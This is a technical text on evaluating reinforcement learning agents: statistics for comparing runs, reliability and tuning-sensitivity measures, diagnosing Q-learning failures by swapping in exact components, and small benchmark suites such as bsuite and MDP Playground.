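On the lock, RandomizedQ's interval includes 0, so its result is compatible with random behavior. An interval of ±16.60 over 20 runs implies a standard deviation of roughly 36 points between runs. Some runs probably found the better lock early while others didn't. If so, few runs scored close to the average. ReversedQ scored higher and was far more consistent. Its score of 78.78 includes the episodes in which it was still exploring, so the score doesn't show that its final policy was poor.

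Faster updates without resets helped most on the lock and not at all on the chain. Miskala-Dinç and Prins attribute this difference to the sink, which makes acting on outdated estimates more harmful. They tested each problem at only one size, so the scores don't show whether ReversedQ's learning time grows more slowly with problem size than RandomizedQ's or is only shorter at the size tested.

### Lower bounds and measured failures

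Theorists use combination locks to prove minimax lower bounds, which show that no algorithm can learn faster than a certain rate on the problem that is worst for it. The proofs consider a family of problems that look the same until the agent finds the right action.

In a deterministic combination lock with $H$ steps and $A$ actions, the first mistake ends the attempt, so each failure rules out at most one action at one step. If the correct actions are random, an agent that never repeats a mistake makes $(A-1)/2$ mistakes per step on average, or $H(A-1)/2$ in total. No algorithm can do better on average over all locks, so for every algorithm there is at least one lock on which it can expect that many failures. With 20 steps and 2 actions, the bound is only 10 failures. A systematic agent would fail at most 20 times, so the million episodes that random actions need are due to a weakness of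 random exploration.

Noise makes the bound higher. In a typical proof for $S$ states and $K$ episodes, about $HSA$ combinations of step, state and action look equally good. Each leads with probability ½ to a state that pays 1 at every remaining step, except for one that does so with probability $½ + \varepsilon$. Detecting such a difference takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tries per combination, so the agent cannot reliably find the best one in $K$ episodes if $\varepsilon$ is around $\sqrt{HSA/K}$. Missing it costs about $\varepsilon H$ per episode. Up to a constant factor, the total loss, or regret, over all episodes is then at least

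$$K \cdot H \cdot \sqrt{\frac{HSA}{K}} = \sqrt{H^3SAK}$$

RandomizedQ's regret has a proved upper bound that grows as $\sqrt{H^5SAK}$ up to logarithmic factors, which is a factor of $H$ above the lower bound. On the two-way lock, with 4 states and 500 episodes, this expression is about 5,600, ignoring constants and logarithms. But each episode can earn at most 1, so no agent's regret can exceed 500. The bound is correct but too loose to predict anything about this experiment. It would fall below the largest possible regret only after more than 62,500 episodes.

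A lower bound applies to every algorithm, but it guarantees only that each one does badly on some problem in the family. On any particular lock, an agent with the right combination built in succeeds at the first attempt, so no single experiment can refute the bound. A measured failure applies to one algorithm on one problem with particular settings, and better settings might remove it. RandomizedQ's low score is therefore compatible with its guarantee. ReversedQ's high score doesn't give it a guarantee, and Miskala-Dinç and Prins have yet to prove that RandomizedQ's bound still holds after their changes.

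## Running the test and measuring reliability

On the two-way combination lock, 20 runs were too few to distinguish RandomizedQ from random behavior. The number of runs, the choice of settings and the treatment of failed runs can all change the result of a test, so the experimenter should decide on them in advance. A sensible order is:

1. Write down the prediction and the measure that will decide it.
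2. Fix the number of learning steps, the cutoff for long episodes and the score for a run that diverges.
3. Give the agent and the environment separate random number generators.
4. Tune every algorithm by the same written rule.
5. Run the chosen settings with new random seeds.
6. Report every run, including those that diverged.

The measure should match the prediction, so a test for a suspected fault in the value estimates should measure the value error, not the return. Patterson and colleagues also recommend giving every agent the same number of learning steps, not the same number of episodes. In their example, one agent takes 9,999 steps to finish its first episode and another takes 100, so the first agent starts its second episode with about a hundred times as much experience.

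An experimenter who writes predictions after seeing the results can mistake a chance difference for a real one. If two algorithms are equally good and the experimenter compares them on 20 independent measures, the chance that at least one difference is significant at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, took strict precautions against this in a study of agents with and without memory on a 7-by-7 grid. Reveron-Fonseca saved the plan to a file before the first run, and the software stopped a series of runs if the file had changed. If a run failed, the series stopped until Reveron-Fonseca repeated that run by hand with the same seed. *Memory or a Clock?* treats comparisons added after a look at interim results as exploratory and gives no verdict on them.

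### Separate random seeds and paired runs

A random seed fixes the sequence of numbers that a random number generator produces. Many programs use one generator for everything. If two algorithms use networks of different sizes, the larger network draws more random numbers for its initial weights, so the environment may start the two agents in different places even when both runs have the same seed. If the environment has its own generator, with the same seed in both runs, both agents start in the same place.

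Shared random events make comparisons more precise. If $A$ and $B$ are the scores of two algorithms in runs with the same seeds, the variance of their difference is

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

Suppose both scores have a standard deviation of 10. If they are uncorrelated, their difference has a variance of 200. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls to 40, so the experimenter needs a fifth as many runs for the same precision.

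*Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) uses five seeds, each controlling the initial weights, the sampling of data and the evaluation environment. This can make a run repeatable, but it doesn't guarantee that two algorithms face the same random events. Pairing runs by seed is also limited on a deterministic grid such as Cliff World, where the agents can share only their initial weights and the random numbers used for exploration and replay. Once the agents take different actions, their experiences diverge and the correlation between their results may fade.

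### The number of runs

Suppose a fault makes 5% of runs fail. The chance that $n$ runs contain no failure is $0.95^n$. Seeing no failures also leaves room for a fairly high failure rate. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions. If none of $n$ runs shows an event, its upper end is $3.84/(n + 3.84)$:

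| Runs | Chance of missing a 5% fault entirely | Upper end of the 95% interval after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 43% |
| 10 | 60% | 28% |
| 30 | 21% | 11% |
| 50 | 8% | 7% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 4% |

Patterson and colleagues ran into this problem with DQN on Puddle World, where the agent must reach a goal while avoiding penalized areas. About 5% of runs scored very badly, but a sample of 10 runs contained none of them. Most of the confidence intervals they computed from those 10 runs were too optimistic and missed the true average. They found that 30 runs were enough for an accurate average here, although another set of 30 would have a 21% chance of containing no bad run.

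Finding the fault takes fewer runs than showing that one algorithm has it and another doesn't. If 5 of 100 runs fail with the old algorithm and none of 100 with the new one, the difference is not quite significant at the 5% level. If both algorithms failed equally often, five failures would all come from the same algorithm about 6% of the time.

For a difference in average scores, the usual formula gives the number of runs per algorithm as

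$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the true difference. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, calculates that a 5-point gain needs 16 runs per version, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99. The formula assumes that averages are roughly normally distributed, so it is unsafe when a few disastrous runs dominate the average.

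The number of runs needed also depends on the measure. Reveron-Fonseca estimated that about ten pairs of runs could detect a 10-point difference in final success rate, but that a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had learned the task would need about a hundred. The verdict depended on whether two consecutive evaluations passed a threshold, and 76% of its variation came from chance in the evaluation episodes. On a diagnostic MDP, the experimenter can avoid this noise by computing the learned policy's expected return from the transition probabilities.

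Extra evaluation episodes cannot replace extra training runs. In Cliff World, for example, a greedy agent that always starts in the same cell gets the same return in each of 1,000 evaluation episodes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two papers on language models, both treat the training seed as the unit of replication, no matter how many questions each trained model answers.

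*Probe with Participation Trophies* compares paired runs with a permutation test. If two algorithms are equally good and the differences between paired runs are symmetric around zero, each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. The test tries every combination of signs and counts how often the total is at least as large in magnitude as the observed one. Five pairs give only 32 combinations. Even if all five differences favor the same algorithm, the p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%, so five pairs cannot give a significant result at the 5% level.

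### How an average hid DQN's failures

Patterson trained 200 agents with each of two algorithms, DQN and QRC, on the benchmark problems Mountain Car, Cartpole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm). Each agent learned for 1.5 million steps.

For most of training, DQN's average return stayed at about 250 on Cartpole, where the maximum was 500, and at about −300 on Mountain Car. The confidence intervals were so narrow that they were barely visible. When Patterson plotted 20 randomly chosen agents separately, some DQN agents did well throughout, some did badly, and most switched between the two, while the QRC agents consistently did well. Someone who saw only the average curves could wrongly conclude that DQN reliably learns a mediocre policy.

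The swings disappear from the average because they happen at different times for different agents. If every agent balanced the pole for 500 steps in half of its episodes and dropped it almost immediately in the other half, the average over 200 agents would stay close to 250, although no agent ever scored 250.

One weakness of the comparison is that Patterson chose the settings based on performance after 200,000 steps, less than a seventh of the length of the final runs. Settings that make DQN learn quickly may also make it unstable later. Elsewhere in the thesis, Patterson notes that DQN can do well on Cartpole and Mountain Car if it has enough time and refreshes its target network slowly. DQN was unreliable with the settings tested, but a search based on longer runs might have found better ones.

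### Confidence intervals and tolerance intervals

A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average. If experimenters repeated an experiment many times, about 95% of their 95% confidence intervals would contain the true average. With $n$ runs, an average score of $\bar M$ and a standard deviation of $\hat\sigma$, the common version is

$$\bar M \pm t\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

The multiplier $t$ is 4.30 for 3 runs, 2.26 for 10 and close to 1.96 for large numbers.

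A tolerance interval describes the range of performance across individual agents. For example, it may contain at least 90% of all agents that the algorithm would produce, with 95% confidence. With more runs, the width of a confidence interval shrinks towards zero, while a tolerance interval approaches the actual spread of the agents.

If half of 200 Cartpole agents score 500 and half score 0, the confidence interval for the average is 250 ± 35. With 800 agents split the same way, it would be 250 ± 17. The tolerance interval runs from 0 to 500 in both cases.

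The simplest tolerance interval runs from the lowest result to the highest. Whatever the distribution of scores, the probability that it contains at least a share $\beta$ of all agents is at least

$$1 - n\beta^{n-1} + (n-1)\beta^n$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, this confidence is 8% for 5 runs, 82% for 30 and 95.2% for 46. An experimenter with 46 runs can say with 95% confidence that at least 90% of agents score between the worst and the best result. With 200 runs, the interval can leave out about five results at each end at the same confidence.

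Patterson's tolerance intervals for QRC were narrow and close to the best possible score on all three problems. DQN's interval was narrow on Acrobot, but its intervals on Cartpole and Mountain Car ranged from the worst possible performance to the best.

A 90% tolerance interval can leave out a fault that affects 5% of agents, so the experimenter should also report the number of failures. Individual learning curves show whether half of the agents always fail or all of them fail half of the time, whereas the interval looks the same in both cases.

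### Other measures of reliability

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed seven measures that separate changes within a run from differences between runs. They measure spread with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and risk with the average of a chosen share of the worst results:

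| Where scores vary | Spread | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Within a training run | Interquartile range of changes in score, within a moving window | Worst drops from one evaluation to the next; worst falls below the previous peak |
| Between training runs | Interquartile range across runs | Average final score of the worst runs |
| Between episodes of a trained agent | Interquartile range across episodes | Average score of the worst episodes |

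The interquartile range ignores the lowest quarter of the results, so it can miss a fault that affects 5% of runs. The average of the worst 5% of runs would include such failures, but with 30 runs it depends on only one or two runs. The interquartile mean can also miss rare failures, because it leaves out the best and worst quarters before averaging. Patterson and colleagues saw some DQN agents on Cliff World get stuck in a corner in every episode, while a few others learned to jump off the cliff immediately. An interquartile mean could leave out all of these agents.

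Chan and colleagues found that good typical performance and reliability often don't go together. On simulated robots, SAC and a related algorithm, TD3, had similarly high median scores, but SAC was more reliable on every measure during training. After training, both were relatively unreliable from one episode to the next. On Atari games, Rainbow had a higher median score than a DQN variant called IQN but did worse on many of the reliability measures. The Atari comparison used only five runs per game, so it provides little evidence about rare failures in any one game.

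*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) builds on the two measures of spread during training to study how the choice of rewards affects reliability. Because performance varies within a run, a single final score is partly a matter of luck. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, the return of a typical DQN run had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points over its last 20 evaluations, depending on the version and the problem, so the paper averages over several late evaluations.

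### Tuning and sensitivity

Hyperparameters, the settings chosen before learning, can determine which algorithm does best in a comparison. When Patterson and colleagues ran DQN on Lunar Lander with settings tuned for another problem, it failed, but it did very well after a little tuning.

A sensitivity curve shows how the score changes with one setting, such as the stepsize, which might double from one tested value to the next. If the best score lies at the end of the range, the experimenter should extend the range. If the score changes sharply between neighboring values, the experimenter should test more values between them. In Patterson's experiments on Mountain Car, Q-learning with a neural network looked stable at its best stepsize. At all the other stepsizes, the runs fell into two groups, and some did no better than random behavior. Reporting only the best stepsize would have hidden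 this. But a wide spread of scores at a very small stepsize may only mean that some agents ran out of time.

Choosing the best of many noisy results creates the same upward bias as the maximum in Q-learning. Patterson and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments that tuned DQN on Mountain Car and reported the best average. About 96% of them overstated the performance of the best setting. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds gives an unbiased estimate of its performance, although the search may have missed a better setting.

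Patterson and colleagues also suggest a procedure that takes less computation. The experimenter repeatedly resamples the tuning runs and picks the setting with the best average each time, which shows how much the choice depends on luck. But this still selects the highest of several noisy averages, so the experimenter still needs new runs.

Treating algorithms equally means at least trying the same number of settings for each. Patterson's comparison on Cliff World and four other problems was deliberately unequal, with 6 settings each for QRC and QRC-Huber, 120 for DQN and 360 for SBEED. Trying more settings makes it more likely that one is good, but also that one scores well by chance. If all settings were equally good, the best average would be too high by about 1.3 standard errors with 6 settings, 2.6 with 120 and 2.9 with 360.

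The inequality therefore favored DQN and SBEED, which makes QRC-Huber's good results more convincing. It makes the claim that QRC fails on Cliff World less convincing, because the search covered only six stepsizes and another value of $\beta$ might have helped.

Tuning for each problem separately also hides how much an algorithm depends on tuning. In an earlier experiment on four problems, Patterson ranked the settings within each run and used a voting rule to choose one setting per algorithm for all four problems. QRC was the only algorithm with a single setting that solved them all. But the voting rule uses only the order of the scores, so on Cliff World it would treat a loss of 5 points and a loss of 500,000 alike.

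*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) measures this dependence. Scores are first rescaled so that they are comparable across problems. An algorithm's sensitivity is its average score with the best setting for each problem, minus its average score with the best single setting for all problems. Suppose one setting scores 1.0 on one problem and 0.2 on another, while a second setting scores 0.7 on both. Tuning for each problem separately gives an average of 0.85 and the best single setting gives 0.7, so the sensitivity is 0.15.

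Adkins and colleagues tested versions of PPO on five simulated robots, with 625 hyperparameter settings and 200 runs per setting. Several common ways of rescaling the learning signal raised the score after tuning but made the algorithm more sensitive to its settings. No version both raised the score and reduced the sensitivity. Measured sensitivity also depends on the chosen problems, and adding easy ones on which every setting works can make an algorithm look less sensitive.

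### Diverged runs and episode cutoffs

A run that diverges may end with numbers too large for the computer to store, so it has no final score. Dropping the run or replacing it with another seed removes the failures that a reliability test should find. If the problem has a worst possible score, the experimenter can assign that score to diverged runs and also report how many there were. Baird's problem has no worst possible score because the estimates can grow without limit, so it is better to report the share of runs that diverged.

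Adkins and colleagues excluded any setting that diverged in more than 10% of runs. For the remaining settings, they averaged only the runs that didn't diverge, so a setting that diverged in 9% of runs was treated as if it never did. Most of these cases lay near the extremes of their search, so the effect on their conclusions may be small, but the same rule would completely hide a fault that made 5% of runs diverge.

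Short cutoffs can also hide failures. Patterson and colleagues ran a relative of QRC on Mountain Car with cutoffs at 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. Scores looked better and more consistent with shorter cutoffs. Each step gives a reward of −1, so an episode that ends after 200 steps can't score below −200. The cutoff also helps stuck agents by returning them to the start. Patterson and colleagues recommend a cutoff of at least 10,000 steps for this problem.

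A cutoff also biases the value estimates if the algorithm treats it as a real ending. This mistake lowered the values in the random walk, but it raises them when every step has a reward of −1. With a discount of 0.99, the true value of staying in a corner of Cliff World forever is −100. If every 50th step wrongly counts as an ending, the average target is $-1 + 0.98 \times 0.99\,V$, and the estimate settles at about −34. With a cutoff at 500 steps, it would settle at about −83. The mistake makes getting stuck look better than it is, especially when the cutoff is short.

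## Finding the cause of a failure

Counting failed runs shows how often a learner fails, but not which part of it causes the failures. On a small problem, the experimenter can test each part of the learner by replacing it with an exact version and checking whether the failure disappears. The experimenter can also keep the learner the same and make the problem harder in one respect at a time.

### Q-iteration with exact parts

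Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, used substitution to study Q-learning with neural networks. They started from fitted Q-iteration (FQI), which is value iteration for action values with a network fitted to each round of targets by weighted least squares. DQN works in much the same way between refreshes of its target network. Fu and colleagues built three versions:

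| Version | Targets | Data for each fit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-FQI | True expectations | All states and actions, with chosen weights |
| Sampled-FQI | One sampled next state each | New samples |
| Replay-FQI | One sampled next state each | Samples from a replay buffer |

If a failure appears in Sampled-FQI but not in Exact-FQI, sampling must contribute to it.

They ran these versions on eight problems whose optimal values they could compute. Four were grid worlds with 16 × 16 or 64 × 64 cells. The network's input in these was a separate code for each cell, the cell's coordinates or a random vector. The other four were a chain in which one of two actions sends the agent back to the start, a random graph with 256 states, and versions of Mountain Car and a pendulum task with a finite number of states.

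### Network size, sampling and moving targets

Fu and colleagues tested function approximation alone by running Exact-FQI with equal weights for all states and actions. They compared its error with that of the same network fitted directly to the optimal values. Any difference comes from bootstrapping, because both use the same network and weights. The difference was large for small networks. Fu and colleagues suggest that a network has to represent every intermediate set of values on the way to the solution, and a small network may be able to represent only the final set.

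Estimates diverged in only 0.9% of their experiments with function approximation, where divergence meant that the largest estimate exceeded ten times the largest optimal value. In an appendix, they argue that with linear features, estimates cannot grow without limit if every state and action has some weight in the fit. The pair A and B from the divergence examples contradicts this. Suppose B always leads back to itself and A has a share $p$ of the weight. Each fit then gives

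$$w_{k+1} = \frac{4-2p}{4-3p}\,\gamma\, w_k$$

With equal shares and a discount of 0.99, each fit multiplies the weight by 1.188. The weight shrinks only if A's share is below about 4%. The argument in the appendix assumes a fixed limit on the error of each fit, but in this example the error grows with the weight. The low rate of divergence may therefore not hold for other problems and networks, even with full coverage.

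To measure sampling error, Fu and colleagues recorded the sequence of value functions from one training run and repeated each fit with different amounts of data, so that every version had the same targets. More data gave a lower Bellman error on the states the current policy visits. Samples from a replay buffer gave the lowest error, even though older policies had collected much of that data.

The number of updates per sample also mattered. Too few slowed learning, and too many made the network overfit to chance patterns in its samples. Fu and colleagues then stopped each fit at the point where the exact Bellman error or the exact return was best. They describe the resulting gain as "modest" in one place and "huge" in another. A learner without access to the exact solution could not use either rule, so the gain is an upper limit on what better stopping could achieve. Large networks did better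 than small ones despite overfitting.

One study tested the effect of moving targets by slowing them down. Each new target combined the full update, with weight $\alpha$, and the old estimate, with weight $1-\alpha$. When values are stored in a table, one round multiplies the largest error by at most $1 - \alpha + \alpha\gamma$. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, this guarantees that the error shrinks by at least 10% per round for $\alpha = 1$, but only 1% for $\alpha = 0.1$. The full update was usually fastest and ended with the best policy. Slower targets helped only in the two smallest networks, with 4 and 16 units per layer, and only slightly.

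### Which states should count most?

The data distribution also shifts during learning as the agent's policy changes. Fu and colleagues computed the size of this shift exactly and found almost no relation to the returns. How evenly the training loss weighted the state-action pairs mattered more. In Exact-FQI, the best results came from equal weights, weights based on the average visits of all earlier policies, and weights proportional to the Bellman error.

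These results led to a method called adversarial feature matching (AFM). A second network assigns weights to the states in the replay buffer to make the weighted Bellman error as large as possible, while the value network reduces that error. A constraint keeps the weighted average of the value network's features close to their unweighted average in the buffer, so weight can shift mainly between states with similar features.

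Suppose two states have the same features but different targets, 1 and 0, and the first is nine times as common in the buffer. An ordinary fit gives both an estimate of 0.9, which is far too high for the rare state. AFM can move weight to the rare state without changing the average features, which pulls the estimate towards 0.5. To reduce the error further, the value network has to learn features that separate the two states.

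Fu and colleagues tested several weightings in Replay-FQI, where all the sources of error are present. The scores are average returns over five random seeds, relative to the optimal policy:

| Weighting | 16 units per layer | 64 units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Equal for all states and actions | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Visits of the current policy | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Prioritized replay | 0.42 | 0.49 |
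| AFM, changing the weights | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| AFM, changing which samples are drawn | 0.43 | 0.51 |

AFM's lead over prioritized replay, which samples transitions with large TD errors more often, is too small to mean much with five seeds. More surprisingly, equal weights barely helped here, although they were among the best choices in Exact-FQI. One possible reason is that reweighting cannot add states missing from the buffer, and it makes the fit depend heavily on a few samples from rare states. A part that works well when everything else is exact may therefore work badly in the complete learner.

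Fu and colleagues also checked some of these trends on simulated robots. They did not study overestimation or multi-step returns, although the same approach would work for both.

### A procedure for a failing learner

Suppose a Q-learning agent with a small neural network fails on a 5-by-5 grid. It starts in the top left corner, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the bottom right corner. Moves are deterministic, the discount is 0.9 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The network's output weights start at zero, so all its estimates do too. After 100,000 steps, the agent still hasn't learned to reach the goal. The experimenter makes one replacement at a time, undoing it before the next test:

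| Replacement | If the agent succeeds | If it still fails |
|---|---|---|
| A table instead of the network | Shared weights contributed | The failure doesn't require shared weights |
| Exact expectations instead of sampled targets | Noise in rewards or moves contributed | The failure doesn't require noise |
| Fixed targets, computed from the optimal values | Errors in the learner's own targets contributed | The learner cannot fit correct targets, or lacks data |
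| Equally many updates for every state and action | Exploration or unbalanced data contributed | The learner fails even with complete data |

In this example, a table doesn't help. Exact expectations can't help either, because the grid has no randomness. If using them changed the result, the cause would be a bug or chance.

The agent succeeds with fixed targets, but this alone doesn't show that bootstrapping caused the failure, because the optimal values also contain information about a goal that the agent has never reached. At the start, the target is $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$ for moving down and 0.43 for bumping into the upper wall, so the targets lead the agent towards the goal. The agent also succeeds with its own bootstrapped targets when all states and actions are updated equally often. Bootstrapping therefore works when the data are complete, and the likely cause of the failure is exploration.

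The mistake is visible in the agent's moves. Until it reaches the goal, the agent moves up 92.5% of the time, because all estimates are zero and the program breaks ties by picking the first action on its list, which is up. It would need about 10 million steps on average to reach the goal this way. If the program broke ties at random, the agent would need about 107.

### Faults that interact

Repairing one fault can expose another. If the program handles the end of an episode incorrectly, the fault can stay hidden until the agent reaches the goal. Suppose the program bootstraps from the goal state, as if the episode continued. With a table, this does no harm, because no update changes the goal's entry from its initial value of 0. With a network, updates to other states can change the goal's estimate and make the update targets wrong. Replacing the network with a table would then remove the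 failure and suggest that the network is unsuitable, although the correct repair is to hold the goal's value at 0.

Some failures occur only when several causes are present together. When TD learning diverges on the pair A and B, removing any one part of the deadly triad stops the divergence, so each part can seem to be the only cause when tested this way. An experimenter who instead started with an exact learner and added each part without the others would see no failure.

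If a learner has two independent faults and either one is enough to make it fail, removing only one doesn't help, but adding either one to an exact learner causes a failure. It is therefore worth testing both removal and addition. Four replaceable parts give 16 combinations, and running each 100 times takes 1,600 runs, which is often feasible on a small grid.

### MDP Playground

*MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) presents a generator of small problems with a separate control for each source of difficulty. The controls include the delay before a reward arrives, the number of states the agent must visit in the right order to earn it, the share of such sequences that earn a reward, and the noise in moves and rewards.

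The discrete experiments used 8 states, 2 of them terminal, and 8 actions. If a reward requires visiting three different nonterminal states in order, there are $6 \times 5 \times 4 = 120$ possible sequences. At a reward density of 0.25, 30 of them earn a reward. A full DQN run of 20,000 steps took about 35 seconds on one core of a laptop, while a run on an Atari game took four days of processor time.

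The tests uncovered two problems in existing software. One DQN program scored higher as the reward density rose, but other agents didn't. This led Rajan and colleagues to notice that its exploration rate stayed fixed, while the others' fell over time. In another library, Rainbow did badly on a problem that DQN handled well. Switching off Rainbow's components one by one showed that its noisy networks, which explore by adding random noise to the weights, were broken.

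A longer delay also requires the agent to remember more. If a reward depends on the last $n$ states and arrives $d$ steps late, the agent needs its last $n + d$ observations and actions to behave optimally. An agent that sees only the current state therefore faces state aliasing as well as a delay. The software also provides the complete underlying state, so an experimenter can give it to the agent and check whether the delay still hurts performance. Noise in the moves sometimes improved performance because it made up for too little exploration.

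Controls can also affect each other. In a task where the agent moves an object to a target, the best range of actions was smaller when time steps were longer. The distance covered in one step is the action multiplied by the length of the step, so a change in one can offset a change in the other.

Reward density, the share of transitions that earn a reward, is a particularly unreliable measure of difficulty. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) describes a graph with 101 transitions, 3 of which earn a reward. Removing four unrewarded transitions raises the density from 2.97% to 3.09%, but an agent acting at random then reaches the exit less often because it has lost useful routes.

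### Colosseum and Pharos

Colosseum computes difficulty from the finished problem. Conserva and Rauber also used it to compare algorithms, with 20 runs of up to 500,000 steps on each problem. In problems without episodes, Q-learning with optimistic exploration had an average rescaled regret (lower is better) of 0.38 when the agent's chosen actions always took effect, and 0.85 when the environment sometimes replaced them with random ones. They explain that a replacement with a very bad action causes a large error in the estimates, which takes many samples to correct. The two averages come from different sets of problems, so the replacements may not account for the whole difference.

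The same comparison shows that a test can measure the wrong thing. PSRL, which repeatedly draws a plausible model of the environment and plans with it, did well in problems with episodes but badly in most of the others. Its low scores in those problems don't necessarily mean that it explored poorly, because its planning was so slow that it often reached the ten-minute limit before finishing a quarter of the steps.

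Colosseum's measures also ignore noise in the rewards, although it can make Q-learning's overestimation much worse.

Colosseum's successor, Pharos, can compute such measures for problems with millions of states and show the agent the same problem as a list of numbers or an image. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, tested how well the measures predict DQN's regret on small grids and simplified versions of the Atari games Freeway and Breakout. A single linear formula for all problems explained only 9% of the variation in regret. Separate formulas explained 60% when the agent saw lists of numbers and 30% when it saw images.

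Images made the simplest grids harder for DQN but the two games easier. The single formula had only one coefficient for the type of input, so it could not represent an effect that changes direction, which may partly explain its poor fit. Separate formulas for each type of problem explained 65%, though they also had more coefficients to adjust. Conserva and colleagues conclude that the measures are poor predictors on their own because they don't capture how hard it is to learn from a given input.

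### The bsuite profile

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) describes bsuite, a set of small experiments that together give a profile of an agent. Bsuite scores each experiment from 0 to 1 and groups the scores under seven headings: basic learning, noise, reward scale, exploration, credit assignment (working out which earlier action led to a reward), generalization and memory. In 2019, the computing time for a full evaluation of DQN cost less than \$6.

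The baseline profiles looked as expected. DQN did well on basic tasks but very poorly on memory and exploration. Bootstrapped DQN, which trains several value estimates and uses their disagreement to explore, had nearly the same profile but did much better on exploration. An actor-critic agent with a recurrent network, which can carry information from step to step, was the only one to do better than random behavior on memory.

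The results at individual difficulty levels are more informative than the summary score. In the memory test, the agent sees a signal at the first step and must choose the matching action at the last. The recurrent agent did well on tests of up to 30 steps and was essentially random on longer ones. Its training procedure passed errors back through exactly 30 steps, which explains the limit.

A low score under one heading could have several causes. Osband and colleagues list Mountain Car under basic learning, credit assignment and generalization, so a failure on it could come from any of the three. The standard analysis records only behavior, so it would miss wrong value estimates that still lead to good actions. The noise tests use only four seeds per noise level, which gives an 81% chance of missing a fault that affects 5% of runs.

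The choice of experiments also affects the profile. Two of the three exploration experiments are versions of DeepSea, and the third requires swinging up a pole on a cart. If one agent solves only the DeepSea versions and another solves only the swing-up task, their plain averages are 0.67 and 0.33. The scores would be reversed if there were two swing-up tasks and one DeepSea. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that bsuite doesn't cover most of the important issues in reinforcement learning, and they planned to have a committee review the experiments every year.

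The code repository for Google DeepMind's *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning (bsuite)* (2019) is now a read-only archive, last updated in April 2024. Researchers who want to adjust the problems themselves can use MDP Playground or Pharos, but neither replaces bsuite's seven-part profile.

Some of bsuite's problems have stayed in use longer than its profile. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) still included a complete bsuite report as an appendix. More recently, *EUBRL* (2025), *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) and *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) used bsuite's DeepSea alongside other small exploration problems.

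## What results on small problems show about larger systems

A failure on a small problem shows that a fault can occur, but not that it does occur in large systems or that repairing it improves them. To test whether it occurs in large systems, researchers need a sign of the fault that they can measure without knowing the true values. To test whether repairing it improves those systems, they need a repair that changes little else, and evidence that scores rise because the fault has shrunk.

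Each claim can be true without the next one being true. An agent that overestimates every action by the same amount has a real fault but still ranks its actions correctly. A repair can also raise scores for reasons unrelated to the fault. Researchers have tested all three claims for runaway values and for overestimation, mostly on Atari games. For squared errors combined with large penalties, there is little evidence on any claim beyond the first.

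### Runaway values on Atari

Baird's counterexample does not show how often deep Q-learning diverges. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), researchers focused for some time on linear function approximation, which has better convergence guarantees. After DQN's first successes, they began running experiments to find out when neural networks learn stably.

Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues ran such a study on 57 Atari games for *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018). They tested every combination of four kinds of target, three choices for the number of reward steps before bootstrapping, four network sizes and seven ways of sampling the replay buffer. They ran each of the 336 combinations three times on each game, for a total of about 57,000 runs of 20 million frames each.

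The experiments clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount of 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. A run counted as "soft divergence" if its largest estimate went past 100. Q-learning without a target network showed soft divergence in 61% of runs.

Double DQN combines two repairs that reduced the problem. The current network chooses the next action and the target network evaluates it, which reduces overestimation and keeps the target still between refreshes. Van Hasselt and colleagues separated these effects by swapping the two networks' roles. The swapped version still reduces overestimation, but its targets move with every update. It went past the limit in 33% of runs, while the two versions that evaluated actions with the target network were the most stable. Overestimation and moving targets therefore both seem to contribute to the problem.

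The other settings mattered too:

| Change | Q-learning runs past the limit | Double DQN runs past the limit |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 reward steps before bootstrapping | 94% to 21% | also fell |
| From smaller to larger networks | 53% to 67% | about 10% throughout |
| From uniform to strongly prioritized replay | 52% to 77% | 2% to 23% |

Larger networks had more runaway values than smaller ones, at least with plain Q-learning, but still earned higher scores. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to be more stable because they can treat states more separately, as a table does, and values in a table can't diverge this way.

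No run produced numbers too large for the computer to store, but estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern with the pair A and B by adding a second learned parameter, $u$, so that the estimates are $w(1+u)$ and $w(2+u)$. If both states get equally many updates, $w$ at first grows as before. But the updates also raise $u$, and they raise it faster as $w$ gets larger. Once $u$ is large, the features $1+u$ and $2+u$ are nearly equal, B's estimate is no longer twice A's, and both estimates shrink to zero.

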